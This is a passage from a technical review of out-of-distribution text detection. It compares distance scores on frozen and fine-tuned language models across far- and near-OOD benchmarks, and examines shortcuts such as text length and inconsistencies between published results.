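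Low anisotropy doesn't guarantee that cosine distance works well either. Li and colleagues tested a cosine score on frozen Llama-2-7B, the successor to the model that Liu and colleagues measured. The score reached 0.996 with SST-2 as the reference set but only 0.866 with 20 Newsgroups, where Mahalanobis distance reached 0.9997. The cosine score was also weak at detecting new intents within one domain. For Banking77, its AUROC and FPR95 match those of an output-based score to four decimal places, so one of the two rows may be a copying error.

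The 20 Newsgroups result is hard to reconcile with the 0.998 that Liu and colleagues report for LLaMA-7B. The difference might come from how the score is defined. Li and colleagues give no formula for it, but their list of computational requirements says it needs "precomputed stats", as Mahalanobis distance does. That would fit a cosine distance to a mean better than a search through stored texts. It would also explain why the score worked on film-review sentences but did poorly on 20 newsgroup topics, since the mean of those topics may not resemble any one of them. The two groups also used different unfamiliar texts, so this remains a guess. A cosine result is difficult to interpret unless the paper defines the distance.

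### A few coordinates can dominate the cosine

The average cosine also doesn't show why the vectors point in similar directions. In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) split the cosine into a sum of one term per coordinate, uᵢvᵢ / (‖u‖ ‖v‖). They averaged each coordinate's term over 500,000 random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia, for BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and XLNet, all with 768 coordinates per vector.

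In GPT-2's final layer, the average cosine was 0.885, and three coordinates contributed about 97% of it. In layers 10 and 11 of XLNet's 12, a single coordinate contributed at least 99%. In its final layer, the coordinate with the largest contribution averaged 180, while the others averaged about −0.08 with a standard deviation of 0.77. Timkey and van Schijndel call such coordinates "rogue dimensions" and conclude that anisotropy comes from a few unusual coordinates and isn't a property of the space as a whole.

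A rogue coordinate can affect a detector in two ways. If it has the same large value in every text, it pushes every cosine towards 1 but barely changes their order. If it varies widely between texts, it can determine the order almost alone. To tell these cases apart, Timkey and van Schijndel removed the top coordinates, recomputed the cosines for the same pairs, and measured how much of the variation in the original cosines the new ones explained. In GPT-2's final layer this was 82% after removing one coordinate and 23% after removing three, and for RoBERTa it was 57% and 30%. In the early layers of most models, removing a few coordinates made almost no difference.

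In those late layers, a few coordinates largely determined which pairs looked similar but had much less influence on the models' predictions. Timkey and van Schijndel also found that these coordinates correlated strongly with a token's position and with punctuation, which is undesirable in a detector that takes its vector from the last token.

These measurements cover individual tokens in four small models from 2018 and 2019. Only GPT-2 has the left-to-right design of LLaMA and Qwen, so the results don't show that the same happens in those models. They do show that an anisotropy of 0.47 or 0.999 isn't enough to judge the harm to cosine distance, because it combines the effects of harmless constant coordinates and harmful variable ones.

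### Why Mahalanobis distance is less exposed

Mahalanobis distance subtracts the mean, which removes any component that all texts share, and divides by the variance, which stops a highly variable coordinate from dominating. Apart from errors in estimating the covariance, its ranking would stay the same if all the vectors were shifted by a constant or some coordinates were stretched a hundredfold.

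Liu and colleagues also use the narrow cone to explain why a fine-tuned RoBERTa-large often mistook a question about bills for one about a bank balance in their near-OOD banking test. With cosine distance, RoBERTa's AUROC was 0.793, against 0.964 for a fine-tuned LLaMA-7B. But with Mahalanobis distance, which a shared direction should hardly affect, RoBERTa still reached only 0.821, against 0.958 for LLaMA. Most of the gap therefore seems to come from something other than the narrow cone, such as how well each model's vectors represent the difference between the two intents.

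Ganguly and colleagues repeat the claim that large language models spread their vectors uniformly, citing Liu and colleagues, and build their filter on it. One of their own comparisons suggests that the spread is less even. When they separated 10,000 safe texts from 2,000 toxic ones, Euclidean distance from the safe mean reached an AUROC of 0.733 and Mahalanobis distance reached 0.944. If the safe vectors had varied equally in every direction, the two distances would have ranked the texts identically. The vectors came from models built specifically to produce sentence vectors, so the result may not apply to the raw hidden states of a language model.

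"Evenly spread" can mean that the vectors have no shared direction, or that they vary equally in all directions. Anisotropy measures only whether there is a shared direction. Mahalanobis distance improves on Euclidean distance when the vectors vary more in some directions than in others, so low anisotropy is not a reason to leave out Mahalanobis distance.

### Centring and standardising before the cosine

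A developer who prefers cosine distance can first apply similar corrections, such as centring, which subtracts the reference mean from every vector. In the worked example, centring moves the reference texts to (±2, ±0.5), A to (3, 0) and B to (0, 1.5). The cosine distance to the nearest reference text rises from 0.0009 to 0.030 for A and from 0.0037 to 0.757 for B, so B's distance goes from about four times A's to about 25 times A's.

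Standardising also divides each coordinate by its standard deviation. Timkey and van Schijndel found that, after this step, cosines between words agreed better with human judgements of similarity, and the later layers no longer looked worse than the early ones. They tested word similarity rather than the detection of unfamiliar text, and the worked example shows why the benefit may not carry over. After standardising, the reference texts are at (±1, ±1), A is at (1.5, 0), B at (0, 3) and C at (5, 0). All three new texts now have the same cosine distance to the nearest reference text, 0.293. Their lengths, 1.5, 3 and 5, are exactly their Mahalanobis distances before squaring, but cosine distance ignores length. With thousands of coordinates, the directions of the vectors would still carry information, so the loss should be less complete than in this example.

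Anyone with the stored vectors can test the cone explanation. If a shared direction hurts cosine distance in RoBERTa, centring the vectors should recover much of the AUROC lost on SST-2. If a few variable coordinates are responsible, centring alone should help less than standardising, and removing the top three coordinates should noticeably change the ranking of texts. The same test on LLaMA or Qwen would show whether their cosine scores depend on the whole vector or on a few coordinates.

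## Text from a different domain

The case against fine-tuning began with a far-OOD test by Uppaal and colleagues. They used 20 Newsgroups as the reference set and took unfamiliar texts from seven other collections: SST-2, NewsCategory, the out-of-scope queries of CLINC150, IMDB's full-length film reviews, the image captions of Multi30K, and RTE and MNLI, which contain pairs of sentences for testing whether one follows from the other. Each text's vector was RoBERTa-base's hidden state for the start-of-text token, which has the same role as BERT's classification token.

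They compared the frozen model with four fine-tuned versions. The simplest learned to sort the newsgroup posts into their 20 topics with cross-entropy loss. TAPT (task-adaptive pretraining) did the same after three epochs of predicting masked words in the posts. SupCon added a contrastive loss to the classification loss, and the last version followed Zhou and colleagues' method. The table gives each model's FPR95 with Mahalanobis distance.

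| Unfamiliar texts | Frozen | Cross-entropy | TAPT | SupCon | Zhou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 0% | 8.7% | 8.8% | 9.4% | 1.5% |
| MNLI | 0% | 16.6% | 17.5% | 15.6% | 22.4% |
| RTE | 0% | 28.5% | 35.2% | 24.8% | 31.2% |
| IMDB | 1.2% | 20.6% | 15.9% | 15.0% | 14.4% |
| Multi30K | 0% | 17.5% | 16.7% | 20.1% | 0.5% |
| NewsCategory | 0% | 23.4% | 24.3% | 21.9% | 38.3% |
| CLINC150 | 0% | 18.9% | 21.3% | 23.0% | 0.5% |

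The frozen model did best in every row. The widest of the seven gaps was on RTE, the example Uppaal and colleagues use, with 0% for the frozen model and 24.8% for the best fine-tuned one. On SST-2, Multi30K and CLINC150, the method of Zhou and colleagues let through at most 1.5% of the unfamiliar texts. That result depends on the distance used, since the same method let through between 39% and 85% with the nearest-neighbour score.

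The fine-tuned models could also have done better than the table suggests. SupCon accepted 24.8% of the RTE texts after ten epochs of training, but only 18.0% after one. The choice of vector matters even more. *Holistic Sentence Embeddings for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Chen, Bi and colleagues, 2022) tested RoBERTa-base fine-tuned on 20 Newsgroups. Taking the vector from the classification token at the last layer, as was then standard, gave an average FPR95 of 15.8% over the unfamiliar collections. Averaging all tokens at all layers of the same model lowered it to 1.4%. The frozen model's advantage on this benchmark is therefore partly due to a poor choice of vector from the fine-tuned model.

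### The domain-cluster explanation

Uppaal and colleagues attribute their result to how the vectors cluster. In the pretrained model, all newsgroup posts lie in one cluster whatever their topic, while texts from RTE and SST-2 lie in clusters of their own, so distance from the newsgroup cluster easily separates the collections. Fine-tuning breaks the newsgroup cluster into one cluster per topic, because the classification loss rewards differences between topics and does nothing to preserve what they have in common. An unfamiliar text then falls between the clusters it most resembles, where it is harder to tell from a familiar text.

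Their measurements of the reference set fit this account. In the frozen model, the mean vectors of the 20 topics are only 1.5 degrees apart on average, while a typical post is 4.3 degrees from the mean of its own topic, so the topics overlap almost completely and the posts form one cluster. After one epoch of cross-entropy training, the topic means are 91 degrees apart and posts are about 20 degrees from their own mean, so the posts form many clusters. These measurements don't show how far away the other domains are.

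*Unsupervised Domain Clusters in Pretrained Language Models* (Aharoni and Goldberg, 2020) provides better evidence on that point, although its experiment did not involve detection. Aharoni and Goldberg took 2,000 sentences from each of five sources: film subtitles, medical documents, European Union law, translations of the Koran, and software manuals. They averaged each sentence's hidden states at the last layer and used a clustering algorithm to sort the resulting vectors into five groups, without using the source labels. They labelled each group with its most common source. For BERT-base, 88% of the sentences came from the source that matched their group's label.

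Pretraining plausibly has this effect because knowing the kind of text helps a model guess a missing word. The phrase "the committee adopted the" is likely to continue with "regulation" in a legal text and is unlikely to appear at all in a software manual. Aharoni and Goldberg's version of this idea is that texts from similar domains occur in similar contexts.

However, much of the difference between domains is in their vocabulary, so sentences can be partly grouped by domain without a language model. Aharoni and Goldberg ran the same test with word2vec, an older technique that gives each word the same vector in every context. When they grouped sentences by their average word vectors, the groups matched the source for 54% of sentences with five groups and 73% with fifteen. BERT-base reached 88% with fifteen.

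The misgrouped sentences also show that "domain" covers more than subject matter. They averaged 11.6 tokens, against 20.5 for the whole collection, which suggests that short texts carry too little information to place. The film subtitle "Oxygen supply at 50%" went to the medical group. Of the 597 sentences from other sources in the software group, 340 contained numbers. With a bank assistant, an odd format might likewise move a legitimate question away from the reference set.

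Aharoni and Goldberg had less success with GPT-2, the only model they compared that reads strictly left to right, as LLaMA does. With five groups, it matched 70% of sentences to their domain, but only 38% when they did not first keep only the directions in which the vectors varied most. BERT-base lost only about two points without that step. The researchers suggest that left-to-right reading explains GPT-2's weaker grouping. These results might have led one to expect decoder-only models to be worse than encoders at far-OOD detection.

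### Frozen LLaMA models

Liu and colleagues found no such handicap in larger decoder-only models. They used SST-2 and 20 Newsgroups in turn as the reference set. The unfamiliar texts came from the other collection and from RTE, MNLI, Multi30K, IMDB, WMT16 (sentences from a translation dataset) and TREC-10 (short questions). They left out IMDB when SST-2 was the reference because both concern sentiment. The AUROCs of the frozen models were as follows.

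| Reference set | Score | LLaMA-7B | 13B | 30B | 65B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Mahalanobis | 0.991 | 0.992 | 0.994 | 0.991 |
| SST-2 | Cosine | 0.990 | 0.990 | 0.991 | 0.990 |
| SST-2 | Highest class probability | 0.905 | 0.939 | 0.881 | 0.776 |
| SST-2 | Energy | 0.368 | 0.571 | 0.651 | 0.544 |
| 20 Newsgroups | Mahalanobis | 0.997 | 0.996 | 0.995 | 1.000 |
| 20 Newsgroups | Cosine | 0.998 | 0.993 | 0.995 | 0.999 |
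| 20 Newsgroups | Highest class probability | 0.441 | 0.622 | 0.533 | 0.616 |
| 20 Newsgroups | Energy | 0.571 | 0.491 | 0.491 | 0.508 |

Both distance scores reached an AUROC of at least 0.990 at every size and accepted at most 0.9% of the unfamiliar texts. Other decoder-only models gave similar results with SST-2 as the reference set. OPT-6.7B, a Meta model of about the same size, reached 0.982 with Mahalanobis distance, and LLaMA2-7B reached 0.991. The exception is the lower AUROC that Li and colleagues reported for the cosine score on 20 Newsgroups.

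The other two scores use the model's output. Liu and colleagues take the probability that the next token after the text is the first token of a class name, such as "positive" or "negative". One score is the highest of these probabilities across the classes. The energy score combines the unnormalised values for the same tokens into a single number. Both assume that the model will predict a class name, which a frozen model has not been fine-tuned to do. After a sentence from a film review, it may well predict more of the review.

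On 20 Newsgroups both output scores are therefore close to guessing. On SST-2 the highest probability is somewhat informative, perhaps because "positive" and "negative" are ordinary words that fit some texts better than others. Even so, LLaMA-7B accepted 32% of the unfamiliar texts with this score, and LLaMA-65B accepted 62%. The hidden states contain the information that separates the collections, but a frozen model's probabilities for a few class names don't reflect it.

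### Comparison with RoBERTa-large

Liu and colleagues also set LLaMA-7B beside RoBERTa-large, both frozen and fine-tuned. With Mahalanobis distance the results were these:

| Reference set | Model | Frozen AUROC | Frozen FPR95 | Fine-tuned AUROC | Fine-tuned FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | RoBERTa-large | 0.971 | 15.2% | 0.969 | 18.3% |
| SST-2 | LLaMA-7B | 0.991 | 0% | 0.993 | 0.4% |
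| 20 Newsgroups | RoBERTa-large | 0.998 | 0.2% | 0.983 | 7.3% |
| 20 Newsgroups | LLaMA-7B | 0.997 | 0% | 0.995 | 0.3% |

The 20 Newsgroups rows can't show that decoder-only models are better, because the frozen encoder already ranks 99.8% of pairs correctly, leaving only 0.2% to improve on. Differences this small are hard to interpret. Among the LLaMA models, for example, Mahalanobis AUROC falls slightly from 7B to 30B and then rises to 1.000 at 65B, but the drop is too small to conclude that the 30B model is worse than the 7B model.

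SST-2 leaves more room for improvement, and LLaMA-7B does better there. Among the frozen models, its advantage in AUROC is a modest 0.020. The difference is larger at the usual threshold, where the encoder accepts about one unfamiliar text in seven and LLaMA-7B accepts almost none. A poor choice of vector for the encoder probably doesn't explain the whole advantage. When Chen and colleagues averaged all tokens and layers of a fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, its AUROC with SST-2 as the reference set was 0.975, still below LLaMA-7B. Their unfamiliar texts came from six collections, five of which Liu and colleagues also used.

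The cause of the advantage is less clear. LLaMA-7B has roughly 20 times as many weights as RoBERTa-large and learned from much more text, and either difference might matter more than the direction in which the model reads. The fine-tuned comparison is also weaker because Liu and colleagues ran the frozen RoBERTa-large themselves but copied the fine-tuned results from Zhou and colleagues' paper.

### Length and format as shortcuts

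A detector can separate two collections by text length alone, without using their topics. According to Chen and colleagues, the average newsgroup post is about 15 times as long as an SST-2 sentence, 6 times as long as an RTE pair and 29 times as long as a TREC-10 question. If 95% of the posts had more than 60 words and every SST-2 sentence had fewer, a rule that flags any text under 60 words would have an FPR95 of 0%, the same as frozen RoBERTa, without using a language model.

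IMDB reviews are about 80% as long as 20 Newsgroups posts, and none of the other collections comes close in length. IMDB is also the only one of the seven collections Uppaal and colleagues tested that frozen RoBERTa-base did not separate perfectly from 20 Newsgroups.

Neither Uppaal and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues compare their detectors with a rule that uses only text length. The nearest substitute is the raw probability of the whole text, which falls with every added token. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2025) report in *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector* that this score, computed with a Llama 2 model of 7 billion weights, has an AUROC of 0.008 for 20 Newsgroups against SST-2, which is near-perfect separation in the wrong direction. They attribute this to the short length of the SST-2 texts. With its sign flipped, this score, which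 depends heavily on length, would have an AUROC of 0.992, close to those of the distance scores.

Length is not the whole explanation. It gives little help in separating 20 Newsgroups from IMDB, but frozen RoBERTa-base with Mahalanobis distance still reached an AUROC of 0.990 on this pair and accepted only 1.2% of the reviews. The two collections differ in both subject and format. Newsgroup posts can contain quoted replies, signatures and e-mail-style headers, which film reviews lack, so this test can't show that the detector responds to the subject.

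In the opposite case, IMDB is the reference set and SST-2 is the unfamiliar collection. Both contain opinions about films, but the IMDB reviews are about 12 times as long as the SST-2 sentences. Frozen RoBERTa-base still separated the two well, which suggests that distance does not mainly reflect subject matter. With Mahalanobis distance it reached 0.996 and accepted 0.4% of the SST-2 sentences, while the best fine-tuned version accepted 62%. With the nearest-neighbour score it accepted 21%, still far fewer than the fine-tuned models.

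This is good evidence that length and format alone can move a text far from the reference set. If a developer built a sentiment classifier on long reviews and wanted it to handle short ones too, all of these flags would be false alarms.

Results from Chen and colleagues hint that length in particular helps in detecting text from a different domain. They trained small classifiers to predict ten linguistic properties of a sentence from its vector, using a RoBERTa-base model fine-tuned on SST-2. The classifier for sentence length was right 49% of the time with the usual last-layer vector and 91% of the time with the average over all tokens and layers, the largest gain of the ten. The same change raised the AUROC for detecting IMDB reviews, which are longer than SST-2 sentences, from 0.70 to 0.98, but it raised the AUROC for detecting new topics in NewsCategory only from 0.834 to 0.838. This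 evidence is only a correlation, since the average also captured grammatical structure better.

### Controls that would separate the causes

The easiest control is to cut every text to the same number of words before computing its vector, and to report the results of a length rule and a word-count detector beside those of the language model. *When Benchmarks Mislead* (2026), a study of fake-news detection, did both. On one dataset, its word-count classifiers matched a fine-tuned multilingual encoder with an F1 score of 1.000 (F1 balances missed cases against false alarms). All the real news in that dataset came from Reuters and the fake news from a set of flagged websites, so the classifiers could succeed by learning each source's style. Far-OOD benchmarks also pair collections from different sources, but zero-shot detectors, unlike these classifiers, don't train on examples of both sides.

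On another of the study's datasets, where the two classes differed in length, cutting articles to 50 words lowered the F1 score only from 0.929 to 0.922, so the classifier evidently did not need the extra length. A similar result for 20 Newsgroups would rule out length as the main cause, but vocabulary and format would remain possible causes.

A tester can also change a text's length without changing its subject. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (2021) includes a test that appends "and true is true" five times to the first sentence of each MNLI pair, and classes this as a background shift. To run a similar test on a bank's questions, one could add polite filler to familiar requests and count how many the detector flags.

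Shuffling the words of a familiar text removes both shortcuts, because its length and vocabulary stay the same. Baran, Baran and colleagues (2023), in *Classical Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Benchmark in Text Classification Tasks*, tested eight existing detectors and found shuffled texts among the hardest to detect. A bank would rarely receive scrambled sentences, so the failure matters little in itself, but it suggests that these detectors depend more on which words appear than on how they fit together.

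### Tests with more room

The easy pairs remain in use partly because researchers have not agreed on a better benchmark. *Beyond Mahalanobis-Based Scores for Textual OOD Detection* (2022) notes that there is no consensus on a benchmark and uses an extension of the same collections. In 2025, Zhang and colleagues again tested 20 Newsgroups against SST-2, RTE and IMDB, and their preferred method scored 1.000 on all three with two sizes of Llama 2.

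Choosing a different reference set from the same collections is enough to make the test harder. Chen and colleagues tried a RoBERTa-base model that had received additional general training to produce sentence vectors, without fine-tuning it on any reference set. It accepted none of the unfamiliar texts when the reference set was 20 Newsgroups, 42% when it was SST-2, and 63% when it was TREC-10. A collection of long posts seems to be an unusually easy reference set, and results from it are weak evidence of how the method would perform with a reference set of short questions, like a bank assistant's.

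Newer datasets also leave more room for improvement, but few have been used to test distances in the hidden states of a frozen decoder-only model. Zhang and colleagues detect spam using scores based on text probabilities and a reference set of legitimate messages, and report AUROCs between 0.72 and 0.99. *Text-ADBench* (2025) compares anomaly detectors on vectors from several language models. It finds that scores on a new dataset are largely predictable from earlier results, so a few well-chosen datasets could perhaps replace a long list of similar ones.

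The closest recent test is the SST benchmark of Barkley and colleagues, which compares film-review sentences with texts from other corpora. Frozen Qwen3-4B reached an AUROC of 0.951, slightly below the frozen encoder BERT, and the best fine-tuned BERT reached 0.981. LLaMA-7B's advantage over RoBERTa-large with SST-2 as the reference set may therefore depend on the models, the pooling rule or the unfamiliar texts, and can't safely be attributed to decoder-only models in general.

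## New topics within a familiar domain

Length and format help a detector much less when the familiar and unfamiliar texts come from the same collection. A question about a bill is about as long as a question about a bank balance, uses many of the same words and comes from the same kind of customer. The detector has to rely on what the customer wants, which is usually also what the bank cares about. On this much harder test, detectors that use frozen models with up to 7 billion weights typically mistake more than half of the unfamiliar texts for familiar ones, even when they tell whole collections apart almost perfectly.

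### Why the vectors mix

A hidden state encodes whatever helps the model predict words, including a text's subject, tone, grammar and punctuation, and a distance score combines differences in all of these. Two customers who both want a transfer may phrase the request differently, while "how do I replace my card" and "how do I cancel my card" differ by one word. If phrasing varies more within one intent than between a familiar intent and a new one, the hidden states of new requests will be close to those of familiar ones.

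Uppaal and colleagues found that in frozen RoBERTa-base, the mean vectors of the familiar NewsCategory topics are 3.1 degrees apart on average, while a typical item is 9.2 degrees from the mean of its own topic, so the topics overlap heavily. Unfamiliar items were on average only 0.14 degrees further from the nearest topic mean than familiar items were, which is tiny compared with the 9.2 degrees of variation within a topic.

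Liu and colleagues plotted LLaMA-7B's vectors in two dimensions and found something similar. Newsgroup posts, film-review sentences and short questions formed clearly separated groups, but the familiar and unfamiliar banking intents were mixed together. Such a plot can hide separation because it reduces each vector from thousands of numbers to two. Distance scores on the same model's full vectors still ranked about 90% of the banking pairs correctly.

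### The NewsCategory split

For their test within one domain, Uppaal and colleagues put the NewsCategory sections on travel, food, sports, science, the arts, parenting and weddings, among others, on the unfamiliar side. They then compared frozen RoBERTa-base with versions fine-tuned for ten epochs to sort the familiar sections:

| Model | Nearest-neighbour AUROC | FPR95 | Mahalanobis AUROC | FPR95 |
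|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 0.816 | 84.5% | 0.550 | 93.9% |
| Cross-entropy | 0.924 | 48.9% | 0.887 | 47.9% |
| TAPT | 0.918 | 51.3% | 0.876 | 50.2% |
| SupCon | 0.925 | 46.5% | 0.877 | 46.7% |

The cross-entropy row comes from the paper's epoch-by-epoch results because the main results repeat the SupCon numbers in that row, probably by mistake. The difference is too small to affect the conclusion.

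The frozen model, which did best in every far-OOD comparison, now does worst with both scores. With Mahalanobis distance it accepts 93.9% of the unfamiliar items, close to the 95% that random scoring would accept. Fine-tuning splits the news cluster by topic, which hurt far-OOD detection but helps here because it leaves room between the clusters for unfamiliar topics. The fine-tuned models still accept nearly half of the unfamiliar items.

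The overlap between topics explains the frozen model's Mahalanobis result better than its nearest-neighbour result. If the topic means nearly coincide, Mahalanobis distance mostly measures how far an item is from the centre of all the news, and a wedding story need not be far from that centre. A nearest-neighbour score can still show that no familiar item is close to the story. The distances between nearby vectors therefore seem to carry some information about topic, but not enough for a useful detector.

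The split is also easier than many real cases because it keeps similar sections on the same side. A bank that supports card replacement but not card cancellation would have similar topics on opposite sides. However, the result comes from one run of a small encoder, so it is weak evidence about how a larger decoder-only model would perform.

### Frozen LLaMA-7B and fine-tuned RoBERTa-large

Liu and colleagues took the banking domain of CLINC150, made half of its intents familiar and treated the rest as unfamiliar. They report AUROCs for both a frozen LLaMA-7B and a fine-tuned RoBERTa-large:

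| Model | Mahalanobis | Cosine | Highest class probability | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B, frozen | 0.896 | 0.891 | 0.720 | 0.722 |
| RoBERTa-large, fine-tuned | 0.821 | 0.793 | 0.670 | 0.717 |

Here the frozen decoder-only model beats the fine-tuned encoder, the reverse of what one might expect from NewsCategory. The two rows come from different parts of the paper but probably use the same split, since the descriptions match and the RoBERTa results explicitly supplement the main near-OOD table. A reader can't confirm this from the paper, because Liu and colleagues don't list which seven or eight of CLINC150's 15 banking intents make up their "half", or say whether that choice varies across the five random seeds they average over.

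The comparison has no frozen RoBERTa-large, and LLaMA-7B is far larger than RoBERTa-large, so it's unclear how much of LLaMA's lead comes from its left-to-right design. The strength of the RoBERTa baseline is also uncertain, because the paper doesn't describe how the encoder was trained for this test. If the encoder was trained with a plain classification loss, a contrastive loss might have narrowed the gap.

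Despite its lead, LLaMA-7B is still not a good detector. With Mahalanobis distance, it accepts 56.8% of the unfamiliar banking requests as familiar at the usual threshold. Its AUROC on the travel domain is almost identical (0.895), but it accepts 68.0% of the unfamiliar requests there. Larger frozen LLaMA models and fine-tuned ones do better.

New topics within a familiar domain remain difficult to detect after fine-tuning. In the errors Liu and colleagues examined, RoBERTa-large often confused questions about bills with questions about a bank balance. A fine-tuned LLaMA usually separated the two but failed on closer cases such as "what is the balance on my bills".

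### Lower results on Llama 2

Results were less favourable in a 2026 comparison by Li and colleagues, which tested standard detectors on frozen Llama-2-7B as baselines for SCOPE. The table below gives AUROCs from Liu and colleagues for LLaMA-7B and from Li and colleagues for Llama-2-7B.

| Score | CLINC150 banking, LLaMA-7B | CLINC150 banking, Llama-2-7B | CLINC150 travel, LLaMA-7B | CLINC150 travel, Llama-2-7B | Banking77, Llama-2-7B |
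|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 0.896 | 0.799 | 0.895 | 0.861 | 0.671 |
| Cosine | 0.891 | 0.534 | 0.887 | 0.636 | 0.418 |
| Highest probability | 0.720 | 0.890 | 0.584 | 0.912 | 0.468 |
| Energy | 0.722 | 0.887 | 0.637 | 0.920 | 0.418 |

The scores differ between the two studies in ranking as well as level. On CLINC150, distance beats the output-based scores in the first study and loses to them in the second. Liu and colleagues compute the output scores over only the first tokens of the class names. Li and colleagues describe output-based methods as scoring the final probability distribution and don't mention class names. If they used the whole vocabulary, the two studies calculated these scores differently under the same names.

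The two papers' FPR95 figures aren't comparable either, because the papers define the measure differently and a detector can do well by one definition and badly by the other. Li and colleagues report an "FPR@95" of 96.3% for Mahalanobis distance on CLINC150 banking. In their discussion, they treat this as the share of legitimate requests that the detector rejects when it catches 95% of unfamiliar ones. Liu and colleagues use the usual definition, which is the share of unfamiliar requests that pass when the detector accepts 95% of legitimate ones.

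### What could explain the gap

The change from LLaMA to Llama 2 is an unlikely cause. Liu and colleagues compared the two frozen models on SST-2 and the two fine-tuned models on CLINC150 banking. Llama-2-7B did at least as well as LLaMA with both distance scores. On CLINC150 banking, Mahalanobis distance reached 0.967 with Llama 2 and 0.958 with LLaMA. They didn't test frozen Llama 2 on new banking intents, so this evidence is indirect.

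The choice of layer probably isn't the main cause either. Li and colleagues describe their baselines as final-layer detectors, and Liu and colleagues plot vectors from just below the output head, which may be the same place. In a separate analysis of Banking77, Li and colleagues computed Mahalanobis distance at a layer chosen for that boundary and got 0.70, only slightly above the 0.671 in the table. They don't name the model they used, so the small gain may not come from the layer.

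The split could matter a great deal. The appendix to SCOPE lists six boundaries between familiar and unfamiliar text, but none matches the CLINC150 banking column. The only CLINC150 boundary listed treats travel requests as familiar and banking requests as unfamiliar. The column may use half of the banking intents, as in the earlier study, or something else. Even two random halves can differ in difficulty, because a split that separates bank balance from bill balance is harder than one that keeps them together.

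Class labels could also contribute to the gap. Liu and colleagues note that Mahalanobis distance fails with one example per class, which implies that they fit a mean for each class. Li and colleagues don't say whether their version uses labels, but they say it measures movement away from "the IND covariance ellipsoid", which suggests that they fit a single distribution to all the classes. A detector built that way would accept requests that fall between two familiar intents.

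The number of reference texts might matter as much as the labels. Liu and colleagues calculate their scores from the dataset's validation split. CLINC150's standard validation split has 20 queries per intent, so seven or eight intents supply about 150 texts. LLaMA-7B's vectors have 4,096 dimensions, so the vectors for these texts don't vary at all in more than 3,900 directions. The score therefore depends heavily on how the detector inverts the covariance matrix. Li and colleagues divide their data differently and don't describe how they invert the matrix.

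None of this accounts for the fall in cosine distance from 0.891 to 0.534 on the banking requests. The most likely cause is measuring distance to the mean instead of to the nearest reference text, which would also explain SCOPE's low cosine result on 20 Newsgroups. The Banking77 value of 0.418 is less trustworthy because it may be a copying error.

Running both versions of each score on one published list of intents would answer most of these questions. Until someone does, Mahalanobis distance on a frozen 7-billion-parameter model could plausibly have an AUROC anywhere from 0.8 to 0.9 on new banking intents, so it would be wrong to treat 0.896 as the standard result.

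### Finer intents, and changes in wording

Banking77 is harder than CLINC150 in a way that probably matters for a real assistant. It divides banking into 77 intents, while CLINC150 divides it into 15. Li and colleagues treat 38 of the 77 as familiar and 39 as unfamiliar. With so many intents in one domain, most unfamiliar requests are likely to closely resemble a familiar intent.

Their results at selected layers put this beside an easier boundary from the same kind of service. They set each threshold so that the detector should reject about 5% of familiar requests:

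| Familiar requests | Unfamiliar requests | Mahalanobis AUROC | Share caught | Nearest-neighbour AUROC | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLINC150 travel | CLINC150 banking | 0.99 | 92% | 0.94 | 67% |
| Banking77, 38 intents | Banking77, 39 other intents | 0.70 | 18% | 0.60 | 9% |

Both kinds of request are one- or two-line messages from customers to an assistant, so length and tone differ little in either row. The detector does well when the unfamiliar requests concern a different subject but poorly when they concern a different banking problem. Mahalanobis distance also beats the nearest-neighbour score here, though it did much worse on NewsCategory. The best distance for new topics evidently depends on the model and data, and a developer would need some unfamiliar texts to find out which works.

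The same Mahalanobis detector flagged machine-written paraphrases of familiar Banking77 requests almost perfectly, so it responded far more strongly to a change in wording than to a change in intent, whereas a bank needs a detector that responds more to intent. SCOPE's supervised readout, which needs examples of unfamiliar text, scored 0.96 on Banking77 in the detector comparison but 0.45 in the selected-layer analysis, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

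### Better vectors or better detectors

A better distance can improve detection only to a limited extent if different intents produce nearly the same vectors. *Text-ADBench* examines this limit on a larger scale. It fits ten anomaly detectors, without class labels, to vectors of familiar texts from several language models, and tests every combination of vectors and detector on 12 test sets. Most of these sets hold out classes from one collection, so they resemble the near-OOD tests above. The next table gives the AUROC of a nearest-neighbour detector, first averaged over all the vectors and then with the best vectors for each test set.

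| Familiar texts | Unfamiliar texts | Average | Best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 of the 20 newsgroups | the "for sale" newsgroup | 0.594 | 0.746 |
| Reuters items on earnings and acquisitions | other Reuters items | 0.853 | 0.966 |
| Psychology abstracts | abstracts from six other fields | 0.561 | 0.809 |
| Positive IMDB reviews | negative IMDB reviews | 0.568 | 0.734 |
| Wikipedia entries of one class | entries of four other classes (five test sets) | 0.843 to 0.951 | 0.975 to 0.999 |

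Frozen RoBERTa-base separated 20 Newsgroups almost perfectly from every other collection, but detectors have trouble recognising a held-out newsgroup from the same collection as new. Such "near-OOD" tests vary widely in difficulty. Detectors easily separate encyclopedia entries about different kinds of thing, but they struggle to separate positive film reviews from negative ones. An average over several near-OOD tests therefore means little without a list of what the tests contain.

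The "best" column is optimistic because its vectors were chosen using the test results. A bank with no examples of unfamiliar requests couldn't make that choice. Some of the test sets also don't concern topics. In the Enron e-mail set, for example, the familiar messages come from two employees' accounts and the unfamiliar ones from accounts with a single message each, so a detector could succeed by recognising a writer's habits.

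*Text-ADBench* concludes that detection depends largely on the quality of the vectors, and that neural-network detectors have no advantage over simple ones such as nearest neighbours. The second claim has good support. Averaged over all the vectors and test sets, an autoencoder (a network that compresses a vector and flags it if the reconstruction is poor) scored 0.789, while the nearest-neighbour detector scored 0.777 without training a network.

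The evidence that vectors matter more than detectors is weaker. Averaging the published AUROCs over the test sets gives the following ranges:

| What changes | Lowest average | Highest average |
|---|---|---|
| The vectors, averaged over ten detectors | 0.607 | 0.808 |
| The detector, averaged over all vectors | 0.631 | 0.789 |

Poor vectors lower the results by about 0.20, and a poor detector lowers them by about 0.16. The lowest-scoring detector examines each coordinate separately and so ignores how the coordinates vary together. The averages of the five best detectors differ by only 0.04, so for a developer choosing among those, the vectors matter more. The benchmark's ten detectors don't include Mahalanobis distance, so it can't show whether that method's weakness on NewsCategory is typical.

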